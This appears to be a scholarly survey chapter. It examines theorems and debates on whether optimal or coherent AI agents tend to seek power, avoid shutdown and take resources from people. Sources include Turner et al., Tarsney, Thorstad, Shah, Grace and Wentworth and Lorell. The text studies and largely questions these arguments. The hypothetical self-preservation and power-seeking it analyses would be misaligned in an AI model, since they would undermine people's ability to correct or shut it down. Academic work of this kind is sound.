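Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their theorem with a "Bit Universe". Each region is a row of cells that each contain 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gains one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region.

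Suppose one region contains 0110 and another contains 0000. If the agent is indifferent to the first region, it burns all four cells there and uses the energy to fill the second region with 1s. The first region then contains XXXX and the second contains 1111.

If the agent gives both regions equal weight, it keeps the two 1s in the first region, but its best strategy is to burn three of the six 0s and turn the other three into 1s. Someone who lives in the first region and wants it to stay 0110 therefore loses both 0s in either case. Protecting the pattern would take a utility function that assigns value to the pattern itself.

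Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue that plentiful resources elsewhere would not be enough to make powerful machines leave people alone, because an agent that can gain from both the human region and other regions takes from both. Anyone who expects the machines to leave people alone would have to show that stripping the human region uses more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt this, since each square metre of land receives on the order of $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day. They also predict that an agent would trade with people only while trade brought it more than force would.

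The definition of a cheap lunch already excludes these resource expenditures. Building solar panels, the paper's own example, uses energy first and returns it later, so it meets the formal definition only if a single step covers both. Inhabitants who defend their region can also force an agent to use many resources to take theirs. The theorem shows what follows from a profitable opportunity, but not whether people present one.

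The model also represents survival only crudely, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge. A modeller can add a rule that the agent can no longer affect the universe once some region enters a certain state, but the agent is otherwise separate from it.

### A definition of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues return to the Markov decision process in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; conference version 2021). They keep the states, actions and transition probabilities fixed and vary the reward function, which depends only on the state. They ask what the optimal policies for different reward functions have in common.

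Their main example has a start state with three exits. One leads to a shutdown state that the agent can never leave. Another leads to a room on the right with two states, where the agent can stay in either or move between them. The third leads to a similar room on the left, except that the agent can't stay in one of its states for two steps in a row.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there. If $V^*_R(s)$ is the optimal value of state $s$ under the reward function $R$, then

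$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big].$$

The expectation is over a probability distribution on reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns the discounted sum of later rewards into an average per step.

Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent gets the same reward forever, so its power is $1/2$, the average of one such number. An agent in the right-hand room can settle in whichever of two states is better, so its power is $2/3$, the expected maximum of two such numbers. An agent in the left-hand room has power between these values, about 0.59 for $\gamma = 0.9$.

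These figures depend on the distribution over reward functions. If the distribution puts all its probability on a function that rewards only shutdown, the shutdown state has the most power. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that held for every distribution.

### What "tend" means

They get one by swapping rewards. Compare shutdown with the right-hand room for an agent that maximises its average reward in the long run, so that only where it ends up matters. Suppose the shutdown state and the two states of the room have rewards of 5, 2 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders:

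| Reward of shutdown | Rewards of the two states in the room | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 and 0, in either order | shutdown |
| 2 | 5 and 0, in either order | room |
| 0 | 5 and 2, in either order | room |

Whenever shutdown is best, swapping its reward with that of one state in the room makes the room best. Different orders remain different after the swap, so at least as many orders favour the room as favour shutdown. Here, four of the six orders favour the room.

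The general argument requires only that one part of the environment contain a copy of the options in another, up to a relabelling of states. Each reward function belongs to a family made up of all the ways to redistribute its rewards among the states. An action "tends" to be optimal compared with another if, in every family, it is the better choice at least as often as the other. This definition doesn't require a probability for each reward function, but it counts every member of a family equally.

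Turner and colleagues show that, for agents that maximise average reward, optimal policies tend not to settle in any particular state when others are available. An agent may still pass through that state, but it can't leave shutdown, so it has to avoid entering shutdown to end up anywhere else. In the video game Pac-Man, a player that dies immediately can reach only a single "game over" state, whereas one that survives can reach thousands of other outcomes. Survival is therefore optimal under most reward functions on those outcomes, even ones unrelated to the usual score.

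The basic result guarantees only that at least half of the reward functions in each family make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show that this share grows with the number of copies. In the example with two rooms, it is at least three quarters. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die at once.

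The discount factor $\gamma$ also matters. If it is close to 0, only the reward at the next step counts, and with independent random rewards the two rooms are equally likely to be the better choice. Turner and colleagues have a result for all discount factors, but it requires a symmetry that environments often lack.

The optimal choice can also be the state with less power. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between a state with a power of $3/4$ and one with a power of $2/3$. The more powerful state can lead to all the long-run outcomes the other can, plus one more. Yet the less powerful state is optimal with probability $2/3$, because going through the more powerful one is a detour unless the extra outcome is the best. It is therefore not true by definition that optimal policies tend to seek power.

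### What counts as a different outcome

Turner and colleagues assign rewards to states. Assigning utility to histories instead can change the result of the same kind of count, depending on what the histories include.

An agent has two buttons and acts for three steps in a deterministic world. The first press turns a lamp on or turns it off for good. If the lamp is on, it starts out white, and each of the two later presses turns it red or green. If it is off, the later presses have no effect. Four of the eight possible sequences of presses begin with "off".

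In the first case, the utility function ranks interaction histories, which contain actions as well as observations. Each history gets an independent random utility from the same continuous distribution, so each of the eight is equally likely to be the best. "Off" is the best first choice half the time, because the four ways of pressing the buttons in the dark count as separate outcomes.

Now let the utility function rank only the sequences of observations. All four histories that begin with "off" become the single sequence "dark, dark, dark", while the other four still differ. "On" now leads to the best history with probability $4/5$. Coarser descriptions change the answer again:

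| What the utility depends on | Outcomes after "off" | Outcomes after "on" | Probability that "on" is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| actions and observations | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| all observations | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| the last observation | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| whether the lamp is dark at the end | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The differences grow with time. Over ten steps there are 512 observation sequences after "on" and one after "off", so "on" is best with probability $512/513$. If utility also depends on actions, that probability stays at one half. If utility depends only on the last observation, it stays at two thirds. Rewards on states resemble this last case when the agent is patient, because where it settles matters more than how it got there. A random utility function on whole observation histories can therefore produce a much stronger tendency to stay on than a random reward function on states.

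With universe histories, the result depends on whether button presses leave a trace. If every press in the dark leaves a fingerprint on a button, there are four different universe histories after "off", and "on" is again best with probability $1/2$. If the presses leave no trace, there is only one universe history after "off", and the probability is $4/5$. The modeller also has to decide whether an agent that is off can press buttons at all. If it can't, even the interaction history has only one continuation after "off", and the probability is also $4/5$.

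With random utilities on actions and observations, the best behavior would look like arbitrary button-pressing. This is related to the complaint that any behavior fits some utility function on histories. The thesis about survival holds only if goals ignore at least some differences between actions.

### Power without states or rewards

The probabilities in the lamp example stay the same even if the utilities aren't independent, provided the distribution treats all outcomes alike and ties have probability zero. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, builds a more general theory on this kind of symmetry. He drops the assumption that utility is a sum of rewards and allows any utility function on the final outcomes of a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events. For Tarsney, an agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries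 over outcomes.

The argument assumes that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes doesn't change a utility function's probability, that the distribution gives every range of utility functions some probability, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Under these assumptions, if one option gives access to every lottery that another does and to some additional ones, the agent is more likely to choose the first option. It isn't certain to do so, because the additional lotteries may be useless to it.

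An agent will almost certainly strictly prefer the larger of two sets of lotteries if the smaller set lies entirely in the interior of the larger one. The agent can then start from its favourite lottery in the smaller set and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. It would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get the larger set.

The guarantee is weaker if the larger set contains only a relabelled copy of the smaller one. In Tarsney's counterexample, one option gives three outcomes the probabilities $(1/2, 1/3, 1/6)$. The other lets the agent choose between $(1/3, 1/2, 1/6)$ and $(1/6, 2/3, 1/6)$. An agent that prefers the first outcome to the second takes the first option, and one with the opposite preference takes the second option. Each happens with probability one half, so the additional lottery doesn't make the agent more likely to take the second option.

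Tarsney treats survival as a case of inclusion because a living agent could do nothing, and so bring about roughly the same lottery over outcomes as if it were dead. This requires treating outcomes as the same if they differ only in whether the agent is idle or dead. In the lamp example, an agent that has turned the lamp on can never make it dark again, so the options after "on" don't include the one after "off".

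Most real choices also close some possibilities while opening others, so neither set of lotteries contains the other. Tarsney concludes that the thesis is partly true but may not predict much without information about an agent's goals. He expects it to be more useful for agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

### Are all permutations equally likely?

Symmetry is a reasonable way to represent complete ignorance of an agent's goals, but the people who build an agent know something about them. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some permutations are more likely than others, but they argue that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

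Thorstad uses an example to show how much Turner and colleagues' theorem depends on symmetry. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything in the two rooms, so by the theorem optimal policies tend to enter it.

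This is probably not an easy safety measure. The number of outcomes matters only if the agent's goals distinguish between them, and an agent would probably value all the states of Dreamland about the same. In the lamp example, if an agent that chose "off" could display 16 faint patterns, there would be 16 outcomes after "off" and four after "on", and "on" would be best with a probability of only $1/5$. But if the agent doesn't care which pattern appears, the patterns count as one outcome and the probability returns to $4/5$.

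Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives a permutation of his values, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had the swapped values. Listing more crimes he might commit would add many more permutations without making him any more dangerous. Similarly, if a training method reliably gives agents a preference for shutdown, it doesn't matter that most permutations of this preference favour staying on.

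This is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast. It doesn't show that training methods are reliable, and Turner and colleagues could answer that even small errors in a reward function might make shutdown suboptimal. Whether they do depends on which errors training produces, and their model doesn't describe training.

Resisting shutdown also doesn't imply taking power from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies for values of $\gamma$ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but don't prove it. Thorstad notes that seeking power in their sense only means getting into a better position to achieve one's goals, and that an agent could do this to save the whales.

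### From optimal policies to trained systems

An optimal policy uses every opportunity the environment offers, including those that no real agent would find. Turner and colleagues compare this to a lottery, where some policy picks the winning ticket but it would be odd to say that the buyer has the power to win.

Turner and colleagues give a formal example in which an agent chooses between two states. In the first state, the agent can easily reach two final outcomes. In the second, it can easily reach one, and it can reach two more only by finding two particular actions among an astronomical number. With independent uniform rewards, an optimal agent has a power of $2/3$ in the first state and $3/4$ in the second. An agent that will never find the two special actions has a power of $1/2$ in the second state, so it gains power by choosing the first. Turner and colleagues therefore also define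 power relative to the policies an agent can actually come up with.

Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality, noting that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal and that the real world is not fully observable. They instead use retargetability, which roughly means that changing a decision procedure's parameters, such as its utilities, can redirect it from one set of options to another. They show that many procedures are retargetable and that this is enough to produce the same tendencies.

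The lamp example shows why optimality matters so little. An agent that always picks the observation history with the lowest utility also turns the lamp on with probability $4/5$, because by symmetry each of the five histories is equally likely to be the worst. So does an agent that picks one of the five at random. In each case the probability is $4/5$ only because four of the five available histories begin with turning the lamp on, so it doesn't measure how much the agent wants the lamp on.

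Applying these theorems to a trained system requires knowing how changes in training would redirect its behavior. In the theorems, a reward function is the goal that a policy maximizes. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses rewards to adjust the program's parameters, and the resulting policy may pursue something else. The program in Salib's example earned rewards for opening chests and learned to collect keys. Even if shutdown were suboptimal for nearly every reward function, one would still have to find out what policies result from training on those rewards.

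## Does a utility function over histories rule anything out? The dispute of 2018–2024

Turner and colleagues' theorems concern agents that already have a reward function. Some people who worry about advanced AI have tried to argue without assuming one. They claim that a highly intelligent agent will satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and therefore maximise expected utility, which will lead it to protect itself and gather resources. In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out a gap in this argument. If utility functions can rank complete histories, every policy maximises expected utility for some utility function, even the policy of a robot that only twitches.

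### A utility function for every policy

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, supposes that we know what an agent would do after every history. Let its policy be deterministic, with the action $d_t(h_t)$ after the history $h_t$. The following function, a construction that Shah says others had given before, awards one unit for each step at which the agent does what the policy prescribes:

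$$u_d(h) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbf{1}\big[a_t = d_t(h_t)\big].$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows $d$ gets one unit at each of the $T$ steps regardless of chance, so its expected utility is $T$, the maximum possible. A policy that departs from $d$ with probability $q$ has an expected utility of at most $T - q$. So $d$ is optimal, and any other optimal policy behaves the same way with probability 1.

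For the upgradable machine, take $d$ to be "upgrade, then work". Over three steps this policy gets 3 units even if the upgrade breaks the machine, while "always work" gets none. The chance of success no longer matters, so the agent would upgrade even if upgrades always failed.

Adding 1 unit of utility for each action that agrees with the policy works only if all histories are equally long. Suppose the policy is to switch off at the first step, but to work at any later step if the machine is still on. Switching off ends the process with 1 unit. An agent that works at the first step gets nothing for it, but can then follow the policy and collect 1 unit at each of the second and third steps, for a total of 2. Assigning a utility of 1 to histories in which every action agrees with the policy, and 0 to all others, fixes this.

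Randomised policies are a partial exception. The expected utility of a coin toss between two policies is the average of their expected utilities, so it cannot exceed the higher of the two. A utility function over histories can therefore make the coin toss one of the best choices, but never the only one.

### What the axioms still constrain

Shah gives three examples of agents that seem to have no goals: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent whose action after each history comes from a randomly generated table. All three maximise expected utility for the function above, and there is no particular way to exploit any of them. Shah adds that such an agent could even be intelligent in some sense, because it might contain an excellent model of the world that has no influence on what it does.

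Omohundro's argument about contracts loses its force in the same way. An agent that ranks complete histories may pay to switch contracts and then pay to switch back because it ranks the history with both payments highest.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still constrains how several choices fit together. Over three steps the machine has seven complete histories, and there are infinitely many lotteries over them. A utility function fixes the agent's choice between any two of these lotteries with seven numbers, so someone who could offer the agent arbitrary lotteries could catch it breaking the axioms, as Allais caught people. But an agent that only runs the machine makes one choice, of one policy from one set of policies, and nobody can show that a single choice is inconsistent.

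Suppose the agent picks X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday and Z over X on Wednesday. These choices form a cycle over X, Y and Z but not over histories, because Y on Monday and Y on Tuesday belong to different histories and are therefore different outcomes. Philosophers call this way of distinguishing outcomes fine individuation. In a world without chance, the axioms then require only that the agent's ranking of histories be transitive. Its behavior cannot reveal a violation, however long we watch, because each history happens at most once.

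So the statement "this agent maximises expected utility for some function on histories" predicts no behaviour. This doesn't mean that intelligent agents will lack goals, or that an agent with goals can ignore the axioms without loss. Shah objects to inferring goals from intelligence alone. He thinks people may well build AI systems with goals, but that is a claim about people and their methods, and the theorem cannot replace it.

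Shah similarly argues that a slightly wrong utility function need not be catastrophic. If a function that gives each history a utility of 1 or 0 mistakenly gives a 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe, nothing terrible follows. Fear of catastrophe is reasonable for functions that get some broad concept wrong, such as what makes human lives go well, but these are a special group among slightly wrong functions.

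### The traveller who likes to drive

Omohundro's traveller drives in circles from Palo Alto to San Francisco to Berkeley until its tank is empty. If the outcomes are whole journeys, the traveller may like the journey with 15 laps best, in which case it got exactly what it wanted.

People often pay to end up where they started. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The passenger wanted to spend time in Paris and then return, so the airline has not money-pumped them.

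To show a loss, a critic has to compare Palo Alto with 30 litres in the tank to Palo Alto with 24 litres three drives later. This is a loss only if the traveller regards the two situations as the same apart from the fuel and would rather have more fuel. A preference for one city over another doesn't imply either. The traveller might want to be in San Francisco on Monday, Berkeley on Tuesday and Palo Alto on Wednesday, and then even a utility function on states would favour the circle, as long as the state includes the date.

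In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo (2019) concludes that Shah is broadly right but that the issue is more complicated than Shah suggests. Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions he used, but not in the essay's general argument.

### Grace's reply: pressure on real preferences

Grace accepts that any behavior maximises some utility function, but raises two objections. The first is that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, whereas a forecast is about what is probable. Because such a function can be constructed for any behavior, coherence alone rules none out, but it could still make some behaviors far more likely than others.

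Her second objection is that an agent's coherence depends on what it actually prefers and believes, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function for it. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for \$5 a week. It then upgrades to a \$7 membership with added morning classes, and finally accepts a discount of \$1 a week for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays \$6 for an evening-only membership after giving up a better one for \$5. If the program actually wants its user to have money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently each time, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could suppose that it likes this exact sequence of purchases.

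Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside, to show that internal differences matter even when behavior is the same. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree on whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second car will probably drive off once the couple agrees.

According to Grace, the pressure towards coherence can work through the agent itself, through the people or selection processes that produce it, or through competition with more coherent agents. She also argues that this pressure makes agents more goal-directed. Suppose an agent is indifferent to buying or selling a red ball at any price between 10 and 15 blue balls. It could buy at 15 and sell at 10, losing 5 blue balls each time. An agent that corrects this will probably settle on a price of about 12. It is much less likely to start wanting a particular sequence of purchases, or something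 unrelated such as riding a dolphin. It therefore ends up pursuing nearly the same aims as before, with less waste.

An agent that consistently pays \$15 for a red ball on Tuesdays and \$10 on other days has no such reason of its own to change, but its owner may still want to change it. If the owner refuses a red ball at \$13 and the agent buys one at \$15 because it is Tuesday, together they have paid \$2 more than they needed to.

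Grace doesn't claim that this pressure is strong. Humans still make Allais's inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years. She also says it isn't clear that an incoherent agent should want to reform by its own standards, and she assumes that it often will. The traveller shows why this assumption leaves a gap in the argument, because the next drive looks like an improvement at every stop.

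In the discussion below Grace's essay, she and Shah found that they mostly agreed. Grace said an agent weakly has goals if some drive towards something at least sometimes affects its decisions, and strongly has them if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah accepted that coherence arguments give a reason to move from weak goals to strong ones, but he objected to an earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals at all. Another reader suggested changing "imply" to "entail" in the title of Shah's essay, because people often use "imply" to mean only that something is likely, and the title now uses "entail". In April 2021 Grace wrote up the position in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, and Shah approved the summary.

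Ngo was less satisfied, because Grace relies on internal preferences without defining them. The closest she comes to a definition is a tendency to favor certain outcomes across many circumstances, which is again a fact about behavior. He compared utility to a video game character's health points. One can prove theorems about health points, and people do die if they suffer enough damage, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about livers. Another commenter replied that a theorem showing doctors how to use health points to decide which patients to treat first would be a great advance, even without a definition of damage. Ngo granted that a scoring system could help with such decisions. Both points seem right, and they leave Grace's argument strongest for agents whose aims we can identify independently, such as a program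 built to save its user money.

### Short descriptions

Shah himself expects an agent that calculates with an explicit utility function to usually be goal-directed, because such a function would have to be fairly simple. This suggests a way to rescue the original argument. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, finds Shah's reasoning technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between satisfying the axioms and having goals. One possible connection is the length of the utility function's description.

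Shah's function $u_d$ takes about as long to describe as the policy $d$. A few extra lines of code turn $d$ into $u_d$, and one can recover $d$ from $u_d$ by checking which action $u_d$ rewards after each history. Describing the agent as a maximiser of $u_d$ is therefore not meaningfully shorter than describing its policy.

The claim that an agent maximises a utility function with a short description does rule out almost all policies. Suppose an agent acts for ten steps, with two possible actions and two possible percepts at each step. A deterministic policy must specify one action for the first step, two for the second (one for each percept), four for the third, and so on, for a total of 1,023. There are therefore $2^{1023}$ such policies, and most of them take about 1,023 bits to describe. But fewer than $2^{100}$ utility functions have descriptions shorter than 100 bits. If we know the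 environment and have a fixed rule for breaking ties, each function picks out one policy, so at most one in $2^{923}$ policies maximises one of these functions under that rule.

Physical limits also exclude most policies. With 300 two-valued percepts, a random table would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody can build Shah's third agent on that scale.

However, requiring simplicity excludes only the random table, not his other two agents. The twitching robot's policy, "always twitch", is very short, so the utility function "one unit for each twitch" is also very short.

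To tell the robot apart from an agent with a goal, we have to look at several environments. Suppose a car drives on ten road maps with 100 junctions each and can leave every junction by any of four exits. A table of its choices has 1,000 entries of 2 bits each. If the car always takes the shortest route to the station, we can reconstruct the whole table from that one sentence and the maps. If it always turns left, one sentence is also enough, but adding a destination would only make that sentence longer. The goal helps describe the first car because it explains why the car turns left at one junction and right at the next.

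The simplicity reply is therefore a hypothesis about which agents exist, and a fairly good one for agents that people design for a purpose. The axioms don't support it, since they apply equally to a utility function with a million arbitrary entries and one that can be written in a single line. Whether a description counts as short also depends on the language it is written in, as it did for AIXI.

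### Utility on the final state

Limiting what the utility function can depend on also produces a restriction. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, consider a deterministic MDP that runs for $T$ steps, in which only the final state has utility. The policy may depend on the current state and the step number. It counts as optimal only if it does as well as possible from every state at every step, including states it would never visit.

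If the utility function is constant, every policy is optimal. The theorem is that some policies are optimal for no other utility function on final states, and that these are exactly the policies whose choices form a cycle of preferences that includes every final state.

To make this precise, let $f_t(x)$ be the final state that the policy reaches if it is in state $x$ at step $t$. Suppose that at some step $t$ the policy moves to $x$ when it could have moved to $y$. Draw an arrow from $f_{t+1}(x)$ to $f_{t+1}(y)$. If the policy is optimal, the first must be at least as good as the second:

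$$u\big(f_{t+1}(x)\big) \ge u\big(f_{t+1}(y)\big).$$

Conversely, if $u$ satisfies this inequality for every arrow, no single change of action improves the policy, so the policy is optimal by dynamic programming. The policy is therefore optimal for exactly the functions that never increase along an arrow.

If chains of arrows lead from every final state to every other, each final state is at least as good as every other, so $u$ is constant. Otherwise, no chain of arrows leads from some final state $f$ to some other final state $g$. We can then assign a utility of 0 to $f$ and everything reachable from it, and a utility of 1 to the rest, including $g$. This function isn't constant, and it never increases along an arrow, so the policy is optimal for it.

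Suppose only the traveller's final city counts, and every city is one drive from every other. If the last drive starts in Palo Alto, the traveller goes to San Francisco, although it could have stayed or gone to Berkeley, so San Francisco must be at least as good as the other two. If the last drive starts in San Francisco, it goes to Berkeley, so Berkeley must be at least as good as the others. If it starts in Berkeley, the traveller goes to Palo Alto, so the same is true of Palo Alto. All three cities must therefore have the same utility, which means circling is optimal only if the traveller doesn't care where it ends up.

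Wentworth and Lorell's own example is a policy that always stays in its current state. The theorem excludes this too, for any utility function that isn't constant, although a traveller that stays put wastes no fuel. The result seems odd because the final state leaves out the fuel. Let it now include the city and the number of litres left. Staying put is then optimal for a traveller that simply wants fuel. If the traveller circles when it has 30 litres before the last drive, its choices require

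$$u(\text{SF},28) \ge u(\text{PA},30), \quad u(\text{B},28) \ge u(\text{SF},30), \quad u(\text{PA},28) \ge u(\text{B},30).$$

If more fuel is better in every city, these inequalities contradict each other. Each city would be worse with 28 litres than with 30, so chaining the inequalities would make Palo Alto with 30 litres better than itself. But all three hold if less fuel is better, so a traveller that wants an empty tank should circle.

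| What the utility depends on | When circling is optimal | When staying put is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| final city | only if all cities are equally good | only if all cities are equally good |
| final city and fuel | for example, if less fuel is better | for example, if more fuel is better |
| whole journey | if the traveller likes circling | if the traveller likes staying |

Wentworth and Lorell count it as an advantage that this derivation involves no trader and no money pump. They also note that it extends to nearly optimal agents. If each choice on the last drive may fall short of the best by up to $\varepsilon$, circling shows that no two final cities differ in utility by more than $\varepsilon$.

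The theorem depends on there being no rewards before the end. If a utility function can reward each step, any policy can be made optimal by choosing rewards large enough to outweigh everything later. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence restricts an agent only where it acts now to influence something far in the future. They compare this to electric fields, which can take any form given the right charges but must obey strict equations in empty space.

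They call the theorem a toy mainly because it involves no uncertainty. If the agent can't observe the complete state, the proof fails, since the agent can no longer assign a value to each earlier state and act on those values. The agent might also use the world to store information for later, which would change the purpose of its actions.

### Where the restriction comes from

Readers of the essay objected that the theorem begins with utilities on outcomes, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern began with preferences and proved that utilities exist. One of them also asked why a very intelligent machine should belong to the restricted class. No axiom requires an agent to care only about final states. Wentworth replied that a system which makes and carries out long-term plans must behave approximately as if it were maximising a utility function over distant things. This reasonably describes successful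 long-term planning, but it assumes that the system makes such plans, so Shah could accept it without changing his conclusion.

The restriction also depends on paths that merge. One reader described a policy that enters prize room A after coming in by the front door and prize room B after coming in by the side door, although both rooms are open in both cases. If utility depends only on the room, this policy is optimal only if the two rooms are equally good. But if the final state also includes the door used, "room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are different final states, and adding 3 units of utility for going straight ahead makes the policy optimal. Another reader noted that if the process always starts in the same state and paths never merge after they split, every path is the best way to reach its own end.

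This is a serious difficulty when the state describes the whole world. Under the known laws of physics, a complete final state in principle determines everything that came before. A rule such as "never tell a lie" could then be written as a very complicated preference about the positions of molecules in 2050. A utility function on final states of the universe can therefore rule out as little as one on universe histories. The theorem meaningfully constrains behaviour only if the function ignores most of the final state, for example by depending on the city and the fuel but not on the tyre marks.

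### What could show which features matter

The disagreement is now about which features of a history an agent's preferences depend on. In 2026 defenders of the coherence arguments appealed to training. Reinforcement learning often grades what an agent has achieved at the end of a task, so an agent that runs in circles scores badly, and training would tend to remove a preference for doing so. This is a good reason to expect agents that care about outcomes, but it depends on how people train them. Where the grades also depend on how the agent reached the result, by the same reasoning training would tend to produce preferences about actions.

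An agent with such preferences can still be useful, unlike the twitching robot. For example, one trading program might maximize only profit, while a second gets one unit of utility for copying the first whenever the trade is legal and for making no trade otherwise. The second program earns nearly as much if few profitable trades are illegal, and it gains no utility by breaking the law for a larger profit. The practical obstacle is slow feedback, since a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal, whereas a trader's profit is known every day.

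Experiments can provide some evidence about an existing agent. Before the traveller leaves Palo Alto, we could tell it that three drives will bring it back there with 6 litres less fuel. If it stays, it probably cared about fuel and had not thought ahead. If it sets off anyway, that is some evidence that it likes the drive. We could also close a road. An agent that wants to reach Berkeley will look for another route, while one that wants to drive along that road has no reason to. Finally, we could bring the agent to the same junction by two routes and see whether it makes the same choice.

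No finite number of such tests can rule out Shah's utility function, because each test belongs to a new history and the function can assign that history its own value. To predict the traveller's choice in an eleventh test from the first ten, we have to assume that its preferences ignore most of the differences between histories.

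## When a ranking of histories can be written as rewards, 2019–2023

A reward function scores each step on its own, so it leaves out most differences between histories. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, suggested in 2004 that such a function is enough to express any goal. His reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives at each step.

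This claim is stronger than von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. An agent that satisfies their axioms has a utility function $u$ on histories, and we could define the reward for a step $t$ after the history $h$ as the increase in utility, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$. These rewards add up to the right total, but each may depend on everything that came before. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) points out that the hypothesis is trivially true if such rewards are allowed, and that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute them. The naming problem showed that a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, sometimes doesn't exist. In several papers, researchers therefore asked which axioms, besides the usual four, an agent must satisfy before Markov rewards can represent its preferences.

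### Preferences that ignore the past

The economist Koopmans had already found the main condition, stationarity. His *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960) studied preferences over endless programmes of consumption, with no element of chance. Stationarity means that if two programmes start with the same consumption in the first period, the agent ranks them as it would rank the remainders if they started now (HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* gives the formula). From stationarity and a few other postulates, such as continuity, Koopmans derived impatience, a preference for having good things earlier, at least for broad classes of programmes. Epstein (1983) extended the approach to choices that involve chance.

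Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, use a similar axiom for agents in a Markov process. They call it memorylessness. Let $\tau$ be a history that ends in some state, and let $L$ and $M$ be lotteries over what happens from that state on. Then

$$\tau \cdot L \succeq \tau \cdot M \quad\text{exactly when}\quad L \succeq M.$$

Let $t$ be a single transition, made up of a state, an action and the next state. If the agent satisfies memorylessness and the four usual axioms, its utility function has the form

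$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(h), \qquad m(t) > 0,$$

where the empty history has a utility of 0. Because utility functions are unique up to scale and zero point, these are all that $t$ can change in the utilities of what follows. The multiplier $m(t)$ is the change of scale, and the reward $r(t)$ is the change of zero point.

The multiplier acts like a discount factor, but it can be different for every transition. For example, suppose an agent is risk-averse and assigns the utility $1 - e^{-R}$ to a history with total pay $R$. If the first step pays $x$, then

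$$u(t \cdot h) = (1 - e^{-x}) + e^{-x}\,u(h).$$

Working a basic machine pays 1 and has a multiplier of about 0.37. Working an improved machine pays 2 and has a multiplier of about 0.14, while an upgrade pays nothing and has a multiplier of 1. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that the multipliers are unique wherever the agent cares about what follows, so no fixed discount factor can represent this agent.

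The agent that uses the square root of its total pay isn't memoryless. It prefers a certain 3 to a 0.8 chance of 4 when it starts with nothing, but if it has already earned 100, it prefers the gamble, which has an expected square root of 10.158, compared with 10.149 for the certain 3.

Stronger axioms lead to simpler utility functions:

| Condition added to the usual four axioms | Form of the utility function | An agent that satisfies it |
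|---|---|---|
| memorylessness | $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(h)$ | one with the utility $1 - e^{-R}$ |
| memorylessness with one multiplier for all transitions | $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma\,u(h)$ | one that maximises discounted pay |
| additivity | $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + u(h)$ | one that maximises total pay |
| path-obliviousness | $u(h) = \phi(\text{end}) - \phi(\text{start})$ | a traveller who cares only about the final city |

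Additivity allows the agent to plan each part of a history separately and ignore the parts it cannot change, even if they occur in only one branch of a lottery. One test uses a fair coin to choose between a history with total reward 0 and one with total reward 4, and lets the agent add a step with reward 1 to either history beforehand. An agent that maximises expected total reward is indifferent between the two options. The agent with the utility $1 - e^{-R}$ prefers to add the step to the lower-reward history, which gives an expected utility of 0.81 instead of 0.50.

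Path-obliviousness means that only the start and end states matter. Wentworth and Lorell assumed something close to this for their coherence theorem. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest that path-obliviousness suits chess and tennis but not gymnastics, where the judges score the whole performance.

### A walk along a cliff

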